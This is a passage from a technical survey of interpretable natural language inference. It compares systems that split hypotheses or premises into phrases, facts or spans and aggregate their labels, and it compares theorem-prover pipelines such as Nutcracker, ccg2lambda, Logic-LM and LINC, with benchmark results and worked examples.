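Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, split both texts into phrases. Their program pairs two phrases if each is the other's closest match, and pairs any phrase left over with an empty marker. A network gives each pair a probability of entailment, neutral and contradiction, and three formulas turn these into scores for the sentence:

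entailment = [p₁(E) × p₂(E) × … × pₖ(E)]^(1/k)

contradiction = the highest p(C) of any matched pair

neutral = the highest p(N) of any pair × (1 − contradiction)

The program divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get probabilities. These formulas come from fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. They let training adjust the phrase judgements using only labels for whole sentences.

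Suppose the phrases are the four spans of the surfboard hypothesis, and the network gives each of the first three a 0.95 probability of entailment, 0.04 of neutral and 0.01 of contradiction. It gives "carrying a surfboard" 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02. The entailment score is then 0.46, the neutral score 0.92 and the contradiction score 0.01. After the division, neutral has the highest probability, at 0.66.

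The labels of the phrases no longer fully determine the label of the sentence. For example, a hypothesis might have two matched phrases. The first has a 0.95 probability of entailment and a very low probability of contradiction. The second has 0.45 for neutral, 0.40 for entailment and 0.15 for contradiction, so its label is neutral, and the strict rule would return neutral for the sentence. But the formulas give 0.62 for entailment and 0.38 for neutral, so the system returns entailment, and a user who saw only the phrase labels couldn't work out why.

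The system reached 84.53% on SNLI when Wu and colleagues left its language network unchanged, and 87.56% when they trained that network too. They also asked people to mark and label the phrases, and compared the results using F1 scores. When the network saw only the phrases, its F1 was 83% for entailed phrases, close to the 85% agreement between people. Its F1 was only 39% for contradictions, where people reached 71%, and 45% for neutral phrases, where people reached 55%.

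Adding information about the whole sentence to each phrase raised accuracy from 76.33% to 84.53% but lowered the average F1 for the phrases from 59% to 56%. Wu and colleagues explain that this information lets the network work out the sentence's label first and then assign it to a phrase. SLR-NLI prevents this for its short spans by hiding the rest of the hypothesis, and it was still more accurate.

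The word-level natural logic network of Feng, Zheng and colleagues did poorly in the same comparison. Its F1 was 17% for contradictory parts and 2% for neutral ones, although it labelled about 80% of whole sentences correctly. A system can therefore display a complete set of intermediate labels and reach the right verdict even when most of those labels are wrong.

### Two sentences that break the rule

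Suppose the premise is "Exactly one of Ann and Bob sang" and the hypothesis is "Ann and Bob sang". The parts are "Ann sang" and "Bob sang". Either could be true, so both are neutral and the rule returns neutral. The correct label is contradiction, because they can't both have sung.

Suppose the premise is "A woman is singing" and the hypothesis is "A man or a woman is singing". The premise entails the second part but leaves open whether a man is singing. The rule again returns neutral, although the correct label is entailment.

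In both cases the verdict would be wrong even if the network labelled every part correctly. The second failure comes from treating a sentence as a list of claims joined by "and". *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) bases its method on this idea, drawn partly from Bertrand Russell's theory that all facts are composed of simple ones. The method splits a sentence into small claims that each give a property of one thing or a relation between two. A sentence built with "or" doesn't fit this pattern.

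"Ann and Bob sang" does fit it, so the first failure has a different cause. A premise entails "A and B" exactly when it entails A and entails B, so step 3 is valid for true lists. A premise that contradicts either part also contradicts the whole, so step 1 never wrongly reports a contradiction. But a premise can rule out the combination without ruling out either part, and step 2 then returns neutral instead of contradiction.

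*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) gives an example based on SNLI with three statements:

- If a couple is strolling down a street holding hands, a couple is walking together.
- No couple is walking together.
- Either a couple is strolling down a street holding hands, or a couple is walking together.

Three claims can be inconsistent together even though any two of them can be true at once. If the first is the premise and the other two form the hypothesis, both parts are neutral and the rule misses the contradiction. Comparing the parts with each other wouldn't help, since they are compatible. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that much larger sets can have the same property, so no system that checks claims only one at a time or in pairs can guarantee that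 a whole set is consistent.

Splitting the hypothesis can also lose information about who did what. The premise "A woman is walking and a man is singing" supports the spans "A woman" and "is singing", but it doesn't entail "A woman is singing". SLR-NLI's longer spans help prevent this error, but they make the explanation less precise.

Even "and" doesn't always join separate claims. *ConjNLI* (Saha, Nie and Bansal, 2020) collects real sentences where it doesn't, including one about an album with a running time of "9 minutes and 9 seconds". A program that splits at "and" would produce two claims, that the running time is 9 minutes and that it is 9 seconds. Read literally, the original sentence contradicts both, so the rule would label the sentence as contradicting itself.

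SNLI hardly tests these weaknesses. Saha and colleagues found that about 30% of its examples contain a conjunction, but in 72 of 100 that they sampled, the joined words were the same in both texts. High accuracy on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that the rule will work on more demanding texts. For example, a lease might let a tenant keep a cat or a dog but not both. It would support "The tenant may keep a cat" and "The tenant may keep a dog", so the rule would wrongly conclude that the tenant may keep both.

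### Do language models agree with their own parts?

The rule can also test a model that judges whole sentences. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) gave six language models 1,000 pairs from SNLI, with a list of atoms that Llama 3 8B had written for each hypothesis. The atoms for "two men cut grass by hand" included "There are two people who are men" and "There are people cutting grass". Each model labelled the whole pair, decided which atoms followed from the hypothesis, and labelled those atoms against the premise.

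The researchers counted a model as consistent if its verdict on the whole pair matched its labels for the atoms. Entailment required every atom to be entailed, contradiction required at least one contradicted atom, and neutral required at least one neutral atom and no contradicted ones. They also ignored each model's verdict on the whole pair and used the aggregation rule to build a new one from its atom labels.

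| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs | Accuracy when built from atoms | Consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

Every model did worse when the fixed rule decided the answer from the model's judgments of the atoms. Missing atoms explain little of this, since the list of atoms covered the whole hypothesis in 49 of the 50 examples the researchers checked. The researchers suggest that atoms can be harder to judge than full sentences. SNLI's writers tried to make each hypothesis clearly true, false or uncertain, but a small piece of it may give only a weak hint of the label. Some atoms also have unnatural wording, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich".

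The models sometimes discarded an atom needed to reach the correct label. One premise described a man cycling along a paved trail, and the hypothesis was that he was riding on the sidewalk. GPT-4o correctly labeled the pair neutral, but it did not label the atom "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk" as entailed by the hypothesis, so that atom was discarded. The premise entailed all the remaining atoms, so the rule would have returned entailment.

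Disagreement between the atoms and the verdict is still a useful warning. The published figures imply that Llama 3 8B was wrong on about 46% of its inconsistent verdicts and 15% of its verdicts overall. For GPT-4o the figures are about 24% and 12%. A developer could keep the more accurate verdict on the whole pair and have a person review the inconsistent ones. But the atoms would then only check the verdict and would no longer be the reason for it. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well be more consistent.

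### From strict rules to summed probabilities

*Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) tested the strict rule on all of SNLI's test pairs. The best classifier, based on a newer relative of BERT called DeBERTa, scored 92.38% on whole hypotheses and 91.65% when the rule combined its judgements of separate facts. This small difference understates the rule's effect, because 89.2% of the hypotheses contained only one fact and gave the rule nothing to combine. If the classifier did equally well on those either way, its accuracy on the other 1,057 hypotheses fell by about seven points.

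The share of single-fact hypotheses depends on how finely a program splits them. Srikanth and Rudinger's method produced more than three atoms per SNLI hypothesis on average, including trivial ones such as "There are two people". Smaller atoms help locate a problem more precisely, but they also give the network more chances to make a mistake.

To make networks better at judging facts, Huang built a training set of about 625,000 premises paired with single facts. If people had labelled a premise and its full hypothesis an entailment, every fact in the hypothesis got that label. For the other labels, Huang used existing classifiers to pick out neutral and contradictory facts, and a language model to write more contradictions. The new labels probably include some of the classifiers' errors.

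Huang also replaced the strict rule with one that adds up the probabilities the network gives each label across all the facts and picks the label with the highest total. With this rule, training on single facts instead of whole sentences raised a small DeBERTa's accuracy from 84.2% to 85.9% on hypotheses with two facts, and from 76.5% to 86.6% on those with three. Only 149 test hypotheses have three facts, so the second gain amounts to 15 more correct answers. BERT and a third network, ELECTRA, also improved by seven or eight points on hypotheses with three facts. On the 25 hypotheses with four facts, all three networks got worse.

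Elsewhere Huang reports lower scores for what appears to be the same trained DeBERTa, which makes the gains less certain. Those figures can be used to compare the two rules with judging the whole hypothesis at once.

| How the label is reached | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hypothesis at once | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| Facts, summed probabilities | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Facts, strict rule | 77.1% | 77.9% |

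The strict rule misses entailments because one mistaken judgement is enough to reject them. Of the 29 entailed hypotheses with three facts, it found only six, but it reported no false entailments. Summing found 13 and wrongly reported five others. Huang describes summing as tolerant of errors, since one wrong judgement no longer decides the result.

Summing can also override a real gap in the evidence. In the surfboard example, with the same invented probabilities as before, the totals are 2.90 for entailment, 1.05 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The system would report entailment because three details are supported, even though it had correctly judged that nothing in the premise supports the surfboard.

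The switch also makes a verdict harder to trace. Under the strict rule, a user can point to one neutral part and know that the verdict would change if the premise supported it. Under summing, a user can still see how much each fact added to each total, but the labels alone don't determine the verdict, and often no single fact does either. This is a serious loss for a fact-checker, because a mostly true claim can still contain one invented detail.

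### Parts judged alone lose their context

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026), the newest test of the strict rule, used networks that process both images and text to judge SNLI hypotheses, with photographs as the premises. Judging each fact alone and then applying the rule corrected 468 answers that the networks got wrong when judging the whole hypothesis at once, but spoiled 644 that they had got right. The researchers blame the loss of context and the way one error carries through to the final label.

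Showing the network all the facts together and asking for a single label scored 75.7%, slightly better than the 75.4% from using the original hypothesis. But the network makes the final decision itself, and a user can't verify that it followed any rule. The best version, at 80.3%, trains another classifier on 409 features of twelve candidate answers, such as each answer's confidence and which answers agreed. This classifier receives neither the picture nor the text. It chooses a label first, and the program then displays the reasoning of a candidate that gave the same label, so the explanation is post-hoc. Vethiappan and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's individual decisions are not directly interpretable.

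Fact-checking has a related problem, since each part of a claim may need different evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims. People marked the evidence for each one, and a language model then judged the full rumour from these pieces. Splitting helped considerably when each small claim came with its own evidence and a reliable label. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every claim, splitting did not improve accuracy and often lowered it.

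They also found that wrongly labelling a small claim "unverified" out of caution did less damage than making a confident mistake. The strict rule is more sensitive to a false contradiction than to a false neutral, because a false contradiction overrides the labels of all the other parts, while a false neutral makes no difference if the network labels another part a contradiction.

### Each part is still a black box

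Stacey and colleagues concede that each span judgement is no more interpretable than the output of a standard network. SLR-NLI guarantees that "carrying a surfboard" caused the neutral verdict, but it does not show why the detector judged that span neutral. The detector may have checked the premise for something the man was carrying, or it may have learned that SNLI's writers often add an object to make a hypothesis neutral.

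Splitting the hypothesis may weaken some shortcuts, such as using its length as a clue, because the network processes only one piece at a time. Single words such as "sleeping" can still be clues. Stacey and colleagues expect the method to struggle with ANLI, whose hypotheses are longer.

A person can at least check a short span more easily than a whole sentence. They can quickly confirm, for example, that there is no surfboard in the premise about the wetsuit. Checking takes longer when the premise is a long article, because SLR-NLI marks the part of the hypothesis that failed but not the conflicting words in the premise.

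## Can the premise be split into facts that are checked one by one?

An ANLI premise is a passage of several sentences, most of them irrelevant to the hypothesis, so some systems instead split the premise into a list of facts. A network then compares each fact with the whole hypothesis.

These systems need a different aggregation rule. A premise has to entail every part of a hypothesis, but one relevant fact can settle the matter whatever the rest of the passage says:

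1. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the label is contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any fact entails the hypothesis, the label is entailment.
3. Otherwise, the label is neutral.

If the premise entails every fact on the list and the network labels them all correctly, a verdict of entailment or contradiction is always right, because anything that follows from a fact also follows from the premise. A neutral verdict can still be wrong, because two facts may together entail something that neither entails alone.

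### From a passage to a list of facts

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, built a system called FGLR (Fact-Generated Logical Reasoning) that applies this rule. One of their examples is a passage about *Aspects of Andrew Lloyd Webber*, an album by the Australian singer Marina Prior. The hypothesis is "The album hit number 23 in 1992". FGLR works in four steps:

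1. GPT-3 receives the premise and lists the facts it states. Here it lists three: the album came out in November 1992, it peaked at number 23 on the Australian chart, and it went gold.
2. GPT-3 then receives the hypothesis too, and writes one more fact from the premise that would help to verify it. This fact combines the release date with the chart position.
3. A DeBERTa network reads each fact together with the whole hypothesis. Two detectors score the fact from 0 to 1, one for entailment and one for contradiction, and a score above 0.5 flags it.
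4. The rule turns the flags into a label.

ANLI has labels only for whole pairs, so FGLR learns to judge facts the way SLR-NLI learns to judge spans. Training adjusts each detector's highest score according to the label of the pair.

| Label of the pair | Contradiction detector | Entailment detector |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Should flag nothing | Should flag at least one fact |
| Neutral | Should flag nothing | Should flag nothing |
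| Contradiction | Should flag at least one fact | No training on this pair |

Without this part of the training, accuracy on ANLI falls to 39.5%, not far above guessing. A second loss, which trains all the facts together, adds only 0.2 points.

### The fact written for the hypothesis

The table compares FGLR with an ordinary DeBERTa classifier and with FactAI, a simpler method that applies the ordinary classifier to each fact without special training. All three were trained only on ANLI.

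| System | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 58.5% | 53.7% | 85.0% | 59.6% |
| FactAI | 54.9% | 46.6% | 77.2% | 74.6% |
| FGLR | 60.7% | 49.1% | 80.8% | 70.7% |

FGLR beats the ordinary classifier on ANLI, which is unusual for an interpretable system. But with the larger DeBERTa, FGLR scores 67.7% and the ordinary classifier 68.1%. FGLR also loses more than four points on RTE and on ConTRoL, a set of exam questions about long passages.

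Its large gain on WNLI may have little to do with the rule. WNLI tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. A language model that lists facts tends to replace pronouns with names, so it may have resolved the pronouns before the classifier received the facts.

Adding facts like the one from step 2 to FactAI raised its ANLI accuracy from 54.9% to 57.4%, closing just under half of the 5.8-point gap between FactAI and FGLR. Without these facts, FGLR scores 58.4%, no better than the ordinary classifier.

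In the album example, the extra fact repeats a sentence of the premise almost word for word. Step 1 had split that sentence in two, and step 2 put it back together. A user can easily check the extra fact against the premise, but can't see why GPT-3 chose that evidence. The fact also doesn't strictly entail the hypothesis, since an album released in November 1992 could have reached number 23 in January 1993. If the classifier flags it as entailing the hypothesis, the user has to notice the error without help.

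The greater risk is that GPT-3 predicts that the hypothesis is true and generates a fact to match. The classifier would then only confirm GPT-3's prediction, but the explanation would look sound. Rationale models have the same weakness when the selector determines the label and the classifier only decodes it from the selected text. Stacey and colleagues left these facts out of the training data, partly so that the classifier couldn't learn to guess the label from their wording. That makes a hidden code in the wording unlikely, but GPT-3 could still write a fact that restates the hypothesis.

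### When the answer needs two facts

Suppose the premise is "Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Cara", and the hypothesis is "Ann is taller than Cara". Neither fact alone entails the hypothesis, so the rule returns neutral, although the correct label is entailment.

An extra fact could correct the label without explaining it. If GPT-3 wrote "Ann is taller than Cara", the explanation would just repeat the hypothesis. If GPT-3 instead joined the two original facts with "and", DeBERTa would still have to combine them. In both cases, the step that needs explaining would happen inside a network, where the user couldn't see it.

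Splitting can create this problem even when the original sentence didn't have it. Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, give the example of a sentence that places the village of Šafov in Znojmo District, in the South Moravian Region of the Czech Republic. Their program splits it into three facts: Šafov is in the district, the district is in the region, and the region is in the Czech Republic. The original sentence entails that Šafov is in the Czech Republic, but none of the three facts does on its own. They note that a further inference step could recover the link. FGLR's rule has no such step.

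Stacey and colleagues found that a system can score well on ANLI without combining facts. But when they reviewed 100 validation pairs, in 46% of cases no single fact on the ordinary list implied the whole hypothesis. With the extra fact, the figure was still 21%. One hypothesis was that Shostakovich may have lied about his life in his book. The relevant fact was that some people consider the book *Testimony* a fabrication, with no mention that *Testimony* was his.

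This affects training too, because the entailment detector has to flag at least one fact in every entailed pair, even when no single fact is enough. It therefore learns to flag facts that only make the hypothesis likely. People labelled the facts for 100 pairs, leaving out the extra facts. By their labels, only 24% of the facts that FGLR flagged as entailing the hypothesis did so, compared with 44% for FactAI. A user who read a flagged fact would often find that it didn't justify the verdict.

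FGLR flagged contradictions more accurately than FactAI, with 68% of its flags correct compared with 55%. FactAI tends to predict a contradiction wherever a fact and a hypothesis differ. For example, it labelled the fact that a tennis player was runner-up in ten tournaments as contradicting the claim that she won more than nine titles.

### Marking facts instead of writing them

Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, avoid generated facts altogether. Their system, JEDI (Joint Encoder for Decomposition and Inference), marks facts as spans of the premise. It can't invent a fact, and the user can see exactly where each one comes from. JEDI works as follows:

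1. DeBERTa processes the premise and hypothesis together, and a classifier predicts a label for the whole pair. If the label is neutral, JEDI returns it and stops.
2. Otherwise, JEDI finds words that are likely to begin a fact and pairs them with possible last words to form spans.
3. It labels each span as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or neither.
4. It returns entailment or contradiction only if at least one span has the same label as the whole pair. If none does, it returns neutral.

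To train JEDI, Popovič and Färber needed premises with the relevant words marked. They gave a language model each premise and hypothesis with the correct label, and asked it to highlight the passages that supported or contradicted the hypothesis. In one ANLI premise, Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the newspaper *The Ottawa Sun* in 1988. In the hypothesis, this happened in the late nineties, so the highlight belongs on the part about 1988. The resulting corpus, SYRP (Synthetic Rationales for Premises), covers eight datasets and has highlights for about 990,000 pairs. On a sample marked by hand, 69% of the words highlighted by either the model or the person were highlighted by both.

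JEDI also has to recognise facts that don't bear on the hypothesis. For these, Popovič and Färber took the facts GPT-3 had written for FGLR and used another network to find matching words in each premise. They discarded any fact without a match, since GPT-3 might have invented it.

With the larger DeBERTa, JEDI scored 65.6% on ANLI, and the ordinary classifier scored 68.1%. Much of JEDI's accuracy comes from its first step, which acts as a gate. The gate alone scores 68.2%, and without it JEDI falls to 59.7%. JEDI is therefore close to an ordinary classifier whose entailment and contradiction verdicts need support from a span. The spans can turn such a verdict into neutral, but they can't change a neutral verdict or turn an entailment into a contradiction.

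When the gate returns neutral, the user gets no explanation. FGLR at least lists the facts it rejected, so the user can check whether it misjudged a fact or left one out.

Even a span that JEDI marks may not be the whole reason for its verdict. JEDI encodes the whole premise and the hypothesis together before it looks for spans, so the vectors for a span can carry information from anywhere in either text. FGLR's classifier receives one fact at a time, so nothing else in the premise can affect its judgement of that fact. Suppose a premise says that Ann is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Cara. JEDI might label the span "Ann is taller than Bob" as entailing "Ann is taller than Cara", which is the right verdict but doesn't follow from that span alone, because the span's vectors also reflect the comparison between Bob and Cara.

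### How small should the pieces be?

Some systems split the premise into whole sentences. SenLR trains like FGLR but needs no language model, because it uses the premise's own sentences. Popovič and Färber also built a version of JEDI that judges sentences, and a classifier that labels single tokens and applies the rule to those. The table compares these systems, all using the larger DeBERTa.

| System | Pieces | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | HANS |
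|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | None | 68.1% | 56.0% | 90.4% | 79.1% |
| JEDI, sentence version | Sentences | 67.9% | 57.6% | 90.6% | 83.1% |
| SenLR | Sentences | 67.5% | 56.3% | 86.3% | |
| FGLR | Generated facts | 67.7% | 52.7% | 82.0% | |
| JEDI | Spans | 65.6% | 54.3% | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Token classifier | Tokens | 65.8% | 46.3% | 88.8% | 33.0% |

Splitting the premise into sentences barely lowers accuracy, probably because a sentence keeps related details together, such as the release date and chart position in the album example. Accuracy is lower with smaller pieces, particularly on ConTRoL.

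The token classifier matches JEDI on ANLI but scores only 33.0% on HANS, which tests for shortcuts based on shared words. Popovič and Färber conclude that reasoning over spans makes JEDI less dependent on such shortcuts. But the shortcuts can't fully explain the token classifier's low score. Half of HANS consists of valid inferences, so a classifier that always answered "entailment" would score 50%. To score 33.0%, the token classifier must have rejected at least a third of the valid inferences.

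JEDI is also no more robust than the ordinary classifier, which scored slightly higher on HANS. The sentence version did best, but this doesn't show whether splitting helps, because every HANS premise is a single sentence, so it is never split. These scores come from one trained network of each kind, and McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT classifiers differed widely on parts of HANS, so gaps of a few points mean little here.

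Smaller pieces give the user less to read, but the difference on ANLI is modest. An average premise has 54 words in three sentences, or about 18 words per sentence, while the highlights in SYRP average about ten. For passages of this length, sentences are the better choice unless the user needs to know which detail within a sentence determined the verdict.

Research on splitting claims for fact-checking also favours pieces of moderate size. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split text into claims that suit the network that checks them. Their model produced about 8 claims per text on average and reached an F1 of 71.8%. A method that produced 23 scored 65.5%, and one that produced fewer than 2 scored 65.9%. The methods differ in more than the size of their claims, since another that also produced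 about 8 scored 69.8%.

*TriQua* (2026) tries to avoid the choice by storing a short core fact with its details attached as separate qualifiers. The album's release could be the core fact and November 1992 a qualifier, so a checker could test the date while keeping it attached to the release.

### Invented and missing facts

A missing fact usually leads to a wrong neutral verdict. An invented fact is more dangerous because it can produce a wrong verdict of entailment or contradiction, along with a convincing reason for it.

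Pommeret and colleagues give a precise test for whether a split adds something. They measure the information in a statement by the share of possible situations in which it is true:

I(statement) = −log₂(share of situations in which it is true)

Suppose a cat and a dog can each be in the kitchen or not, which gives four situations. "The cat and the dog are in the kitchen" is true in one of them and carries 2 bits of information. "The cat is in the kitchen" is true in two and carries 1 bit, so splitting at "and" only removes information. But "The cat or the dog is in the kitchen" is true in three and carries about 0.4 bits. Splitting it at "or" would produce a statement that carries more information than the original.

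The same applies to "if". A program that extracted "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would already have made one of the mistakes HANS tests for, before the classifier started. Pommeret and colleagues designed their program to leave such sentences whole, but they have checked only part of its output by hand.

A language model might also replace what the text says with what it learned in training. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested this with biographies of famous people, each with one wrong year. When the instructions told a model with 7 billion weights to correct errors, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the biography. With five other instructions, the figure was at most 0.5%. Under an ordinary instruction to list the claims, a manual check found only one real case in about 1,700.

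The instructions therefore matter a great deal, and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) goes further by requiring its model to copy claims word for word. Yen also found fragments such as "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet", apparently because a sentence was cut after "St."

Splitting programs seem to rarely invent facts when the text is short. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 split passages and found problems in 11, mostly minor, with no invented or omitted facts. Long passages are harder to split. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, report that their splitting program got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI sentences. The clean-up that removes the repetitions can also delete real facts,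 and they haven't measured how often it does. If the program misinterprets a pronoun, it writes the wrong name into the fact, and a classifier that receives only the facts can't correct the error.

Pommeret and colleagues' results suggest that lists of facts can leave out much of the original text. Across six languages, the original texts contained 99.5% of the names and other entities that their test looked for, while the lists contained 82.9%. In the album example, GPT-3's first list left out the singer and the orchestra. Asking GPT-3 to extend its lists recovered some missing facts but also produced more invented ones, and FGLR's accuracy didn't improve. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so current models would probably do better.

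Rewriting facts can make them more useful but less faithful to their source. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) extracted evidence from fact-checking articles in three ways and gave it to Llama 3.3 70B to judge the claims. The model's F1 was 0.68 with sentences copied from the articles, 0.74 with the same sentences rewritten to make sense alone, and 0.81 with evidence that it had written freely. But the freely written evidence scored 0.39 for faithfulness, compared with 0.67 for the rewritten sentences. The faithfulness score is based on whether the new sentence entails the old one, so it detects lost information but not invented additions. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that the freely written evidence may also echo the wording of the claim.

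An entailment classifier can test for both faults. Checking whether the premise entails each fact should catch inventions, and in Yen's biographies this kind of check separated altered years from copied ones almost perfectly. To find omissions, *DecMetrics* (2025) merges the facts and tests whether they support the original text. Both checks rely on another black-box classifier, and neither would catch the failure in the Šafov example. There, the premise entails every fact in the chain, and the merged facts still place the village in the Czech Republic, but a rule that checks the facts one at a time returns neutral.

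## Can a theorem prover check the inference?

Proving that Šafov is in the Czech Republic requires combining three facts, so a rule that checks facts one at a time can't do it. A theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of one formula from others, can combine as many facts as the proof requires. But provers work on formal logic, so a system first has to translate the premise and hypothesis from English into logical formulas. It also adds axioms, which are formulas that state background facts, such as "every woman is a person".

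If the prover can derive the hypothesis from the premise and the axioms, the label is entailment. If it can derive the negation of the hypothesis, the label is contradiction. If it finds neither proof, the label is neutral.

### From two sentences to a proof

Many of these systems use event semantics, which gives the action in a sentence its own variable. "A blonde woman is walking" becomes

∃x ∃e (blonde(x) ∧ woman(x) ∧ walk(e) ∧ agent(e, x))

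In words, some x is a blonde woman, and x is the agent of some walking event e. The hypothesis "A person is walking" and the axiom become

∃x ∃e (person(x) ∧ walk(e) ∧ agent(e, x))

∀x (woman(x) → person(x))

The proof takes four steps:

1. The premise guarantees that such a woman and such an event exist. Call them c and d, so that woman(c), walk(d) and agent(d, c) are all true.
2. The axiom holds for everything, so it holds for c: woman(c) → person(c).
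3. Since woman(c) is true, person(c) is true.
4. Together, person(c), walk(d) and agent(d, c) make the hypothesis true.

Without the axiom, the proof stops after step 1 because the prover treats "woman" and "person" as unrelated symbols and can't rule out that c is a woman and no persons exist. With the axiom, the same steps also show that the premise contradicts "Nobody is walking", whose formula is the negation of the hypothesis above.

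Formulas preserve the distinctions that BERT missed on HANS. A good parser gives "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" the same formula, in which the actor is the agent (the one who pays) and the doctor is the patient (the one who is paid). "The doctor paid the actor" reverses these roles, so the prover finds no proof of it from either sentence.

### Sixty-one proofs in 3,200 pairs

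Bos and Markert's *Combining Shallow and Deep NLP Methods for Recognizing Textual Entailment* describes their entry for the first RTE challenge in 2005. The system combined a theorem prover's results with a count of shared words, and scored 56.25%. The count alone scored 55.5%, so the prover added six correct answers on 800 test pairs.

Bos (2014), in *Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?*, reports that a later system, Nutcracker, produced formulas for nearly 98% of the RTE examples. But without background axioms, its prover found proofs for only 61 of the 3,200 pairs from the second and third challenges, and 54 of those verdicts were correct. The table shows what different axioms added.

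| Source of the axioms | Extra proofs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 12 | 11 |
| WordNet, plus handwritten rules for words such as "say" and "know" | 21 | 18 |
| Patterns learned from RTE's own entailed pairs | 52 | 46 |

Even if none of these proofs overlap, fewer than one pair in twenty received one. Some of the missing proofs can't exist, because RTE's labels don't require strict entailment, as *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) points out.

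The handwritten rules deal with clauses inside other clauses. Nutcracker can't derive "Mary smokes" from "John thinks that Mary smokes", because the translation places the smoking in a separate possible world. An axiom for "know" identifies that world with the actual one, so Nutcracker can derive "Mary smokes" from "John knows that Mary smokes". Bos added a similar axiom for "say", since newspapers mostly report true statements, but acknowledges that it fails when the speaker is lying.

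The cause of the low success rate is disputed. MacCartney and others argued in 2006 that few of the sentences could be accurately translated into logic. Bos blames missing background knowledge, citing the 98% coverage. But coverage doesn't measure correctness, as Bos concedes, and there were no correct formulas to compare the system's with. The extra proofs are better evidence for Bos's view, because they came from adding axioms to formulas the system could already produce. For those pairs, the obstacle was missing knowledge. For the thousands of pairs that never received a proof, either explanation could be right.

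A wrong axiom or word meaning can also make everything provable, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Suppose a program takes "fan" to mean an admirer in the premise "A fan is a useful instrument". Under its axioms, no person is an artefact, so the premise is contradictory and entails every hypothesis. Nutcracker therefore tests each text for contradictions before it tests for entailment.

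Later systems did better on simpler sentences. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) describes how one of them, ccg2lambda, works. A parser assigns each word a grammatical category that determines how it combines with its neighbours. Handwritten templates supply a piece of logic for each category, and these pieces combine into a formula as the words combine. The proof assistant Coq then searches for a proof. The system can add missing word relations as axioms of the form ∀x (s(x) → o(x)), as *Combining Axiom Injection and Knowledge Base Completion for Efficient Natural Language Inference* (2018) explains.

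Martínez-Gómez and colleagues reached 83.1% on SICK with ccg2lambda, slightly below LangPro's best score. Stacey and colleagues note that these provers, like the natural logic programs, don't transfer easily to SNLI.

### A language model translates and a prover decides

In 2023, two research groups replaced the handwritten templates with a language model. They tested their systems on logic problems in which a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given several premises. These three answers correspond to the three NLI labels.

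In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the grammar of a formal language and a few examples, and asked it to translate each problem into that language. A separate program, the solver, then worked out the answer. If grammatical errors stopped the formulas from running, the system used the model's own answer, which it produced by writing out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought). The table gives the results with GPT-4.

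| Dataset | Chain-of-thought | Logic-LM | Problems whose formulas ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (synthetic) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (synthetic) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

Logic-LM did better on four of the five datasets. The exception was PrOntoQA, where every formula ran but 17% of the answers were still wrong. The solver applies its rules exactly, so most of these errors presumably came from formulas that were grammatical but didn't match the text. On AR-LSAT the formulas usually didn't run, so two thirds of the answers came from chain-of-thought, without a proof.

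Pan and colleagues also returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could correct its formulas. This made about 17 more of the 231 AR-LSAT problems run, but only about nine of those gave the right answer. An error message can reveal a missing bracket, but not that the model has confused "above" with "below", as GPT-4 did in one problem.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design but had the model translate each problem ten times and took the most common verdict. With GPT-4, LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points above chain-of-thought. With the prover, StarCoder+, which has only 15.5 billion weights, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 with chain-of-thought. When the models wrote formulas but judged the conclusion themselves, they did no better than when they answered directly, so the improvement came from the prover.

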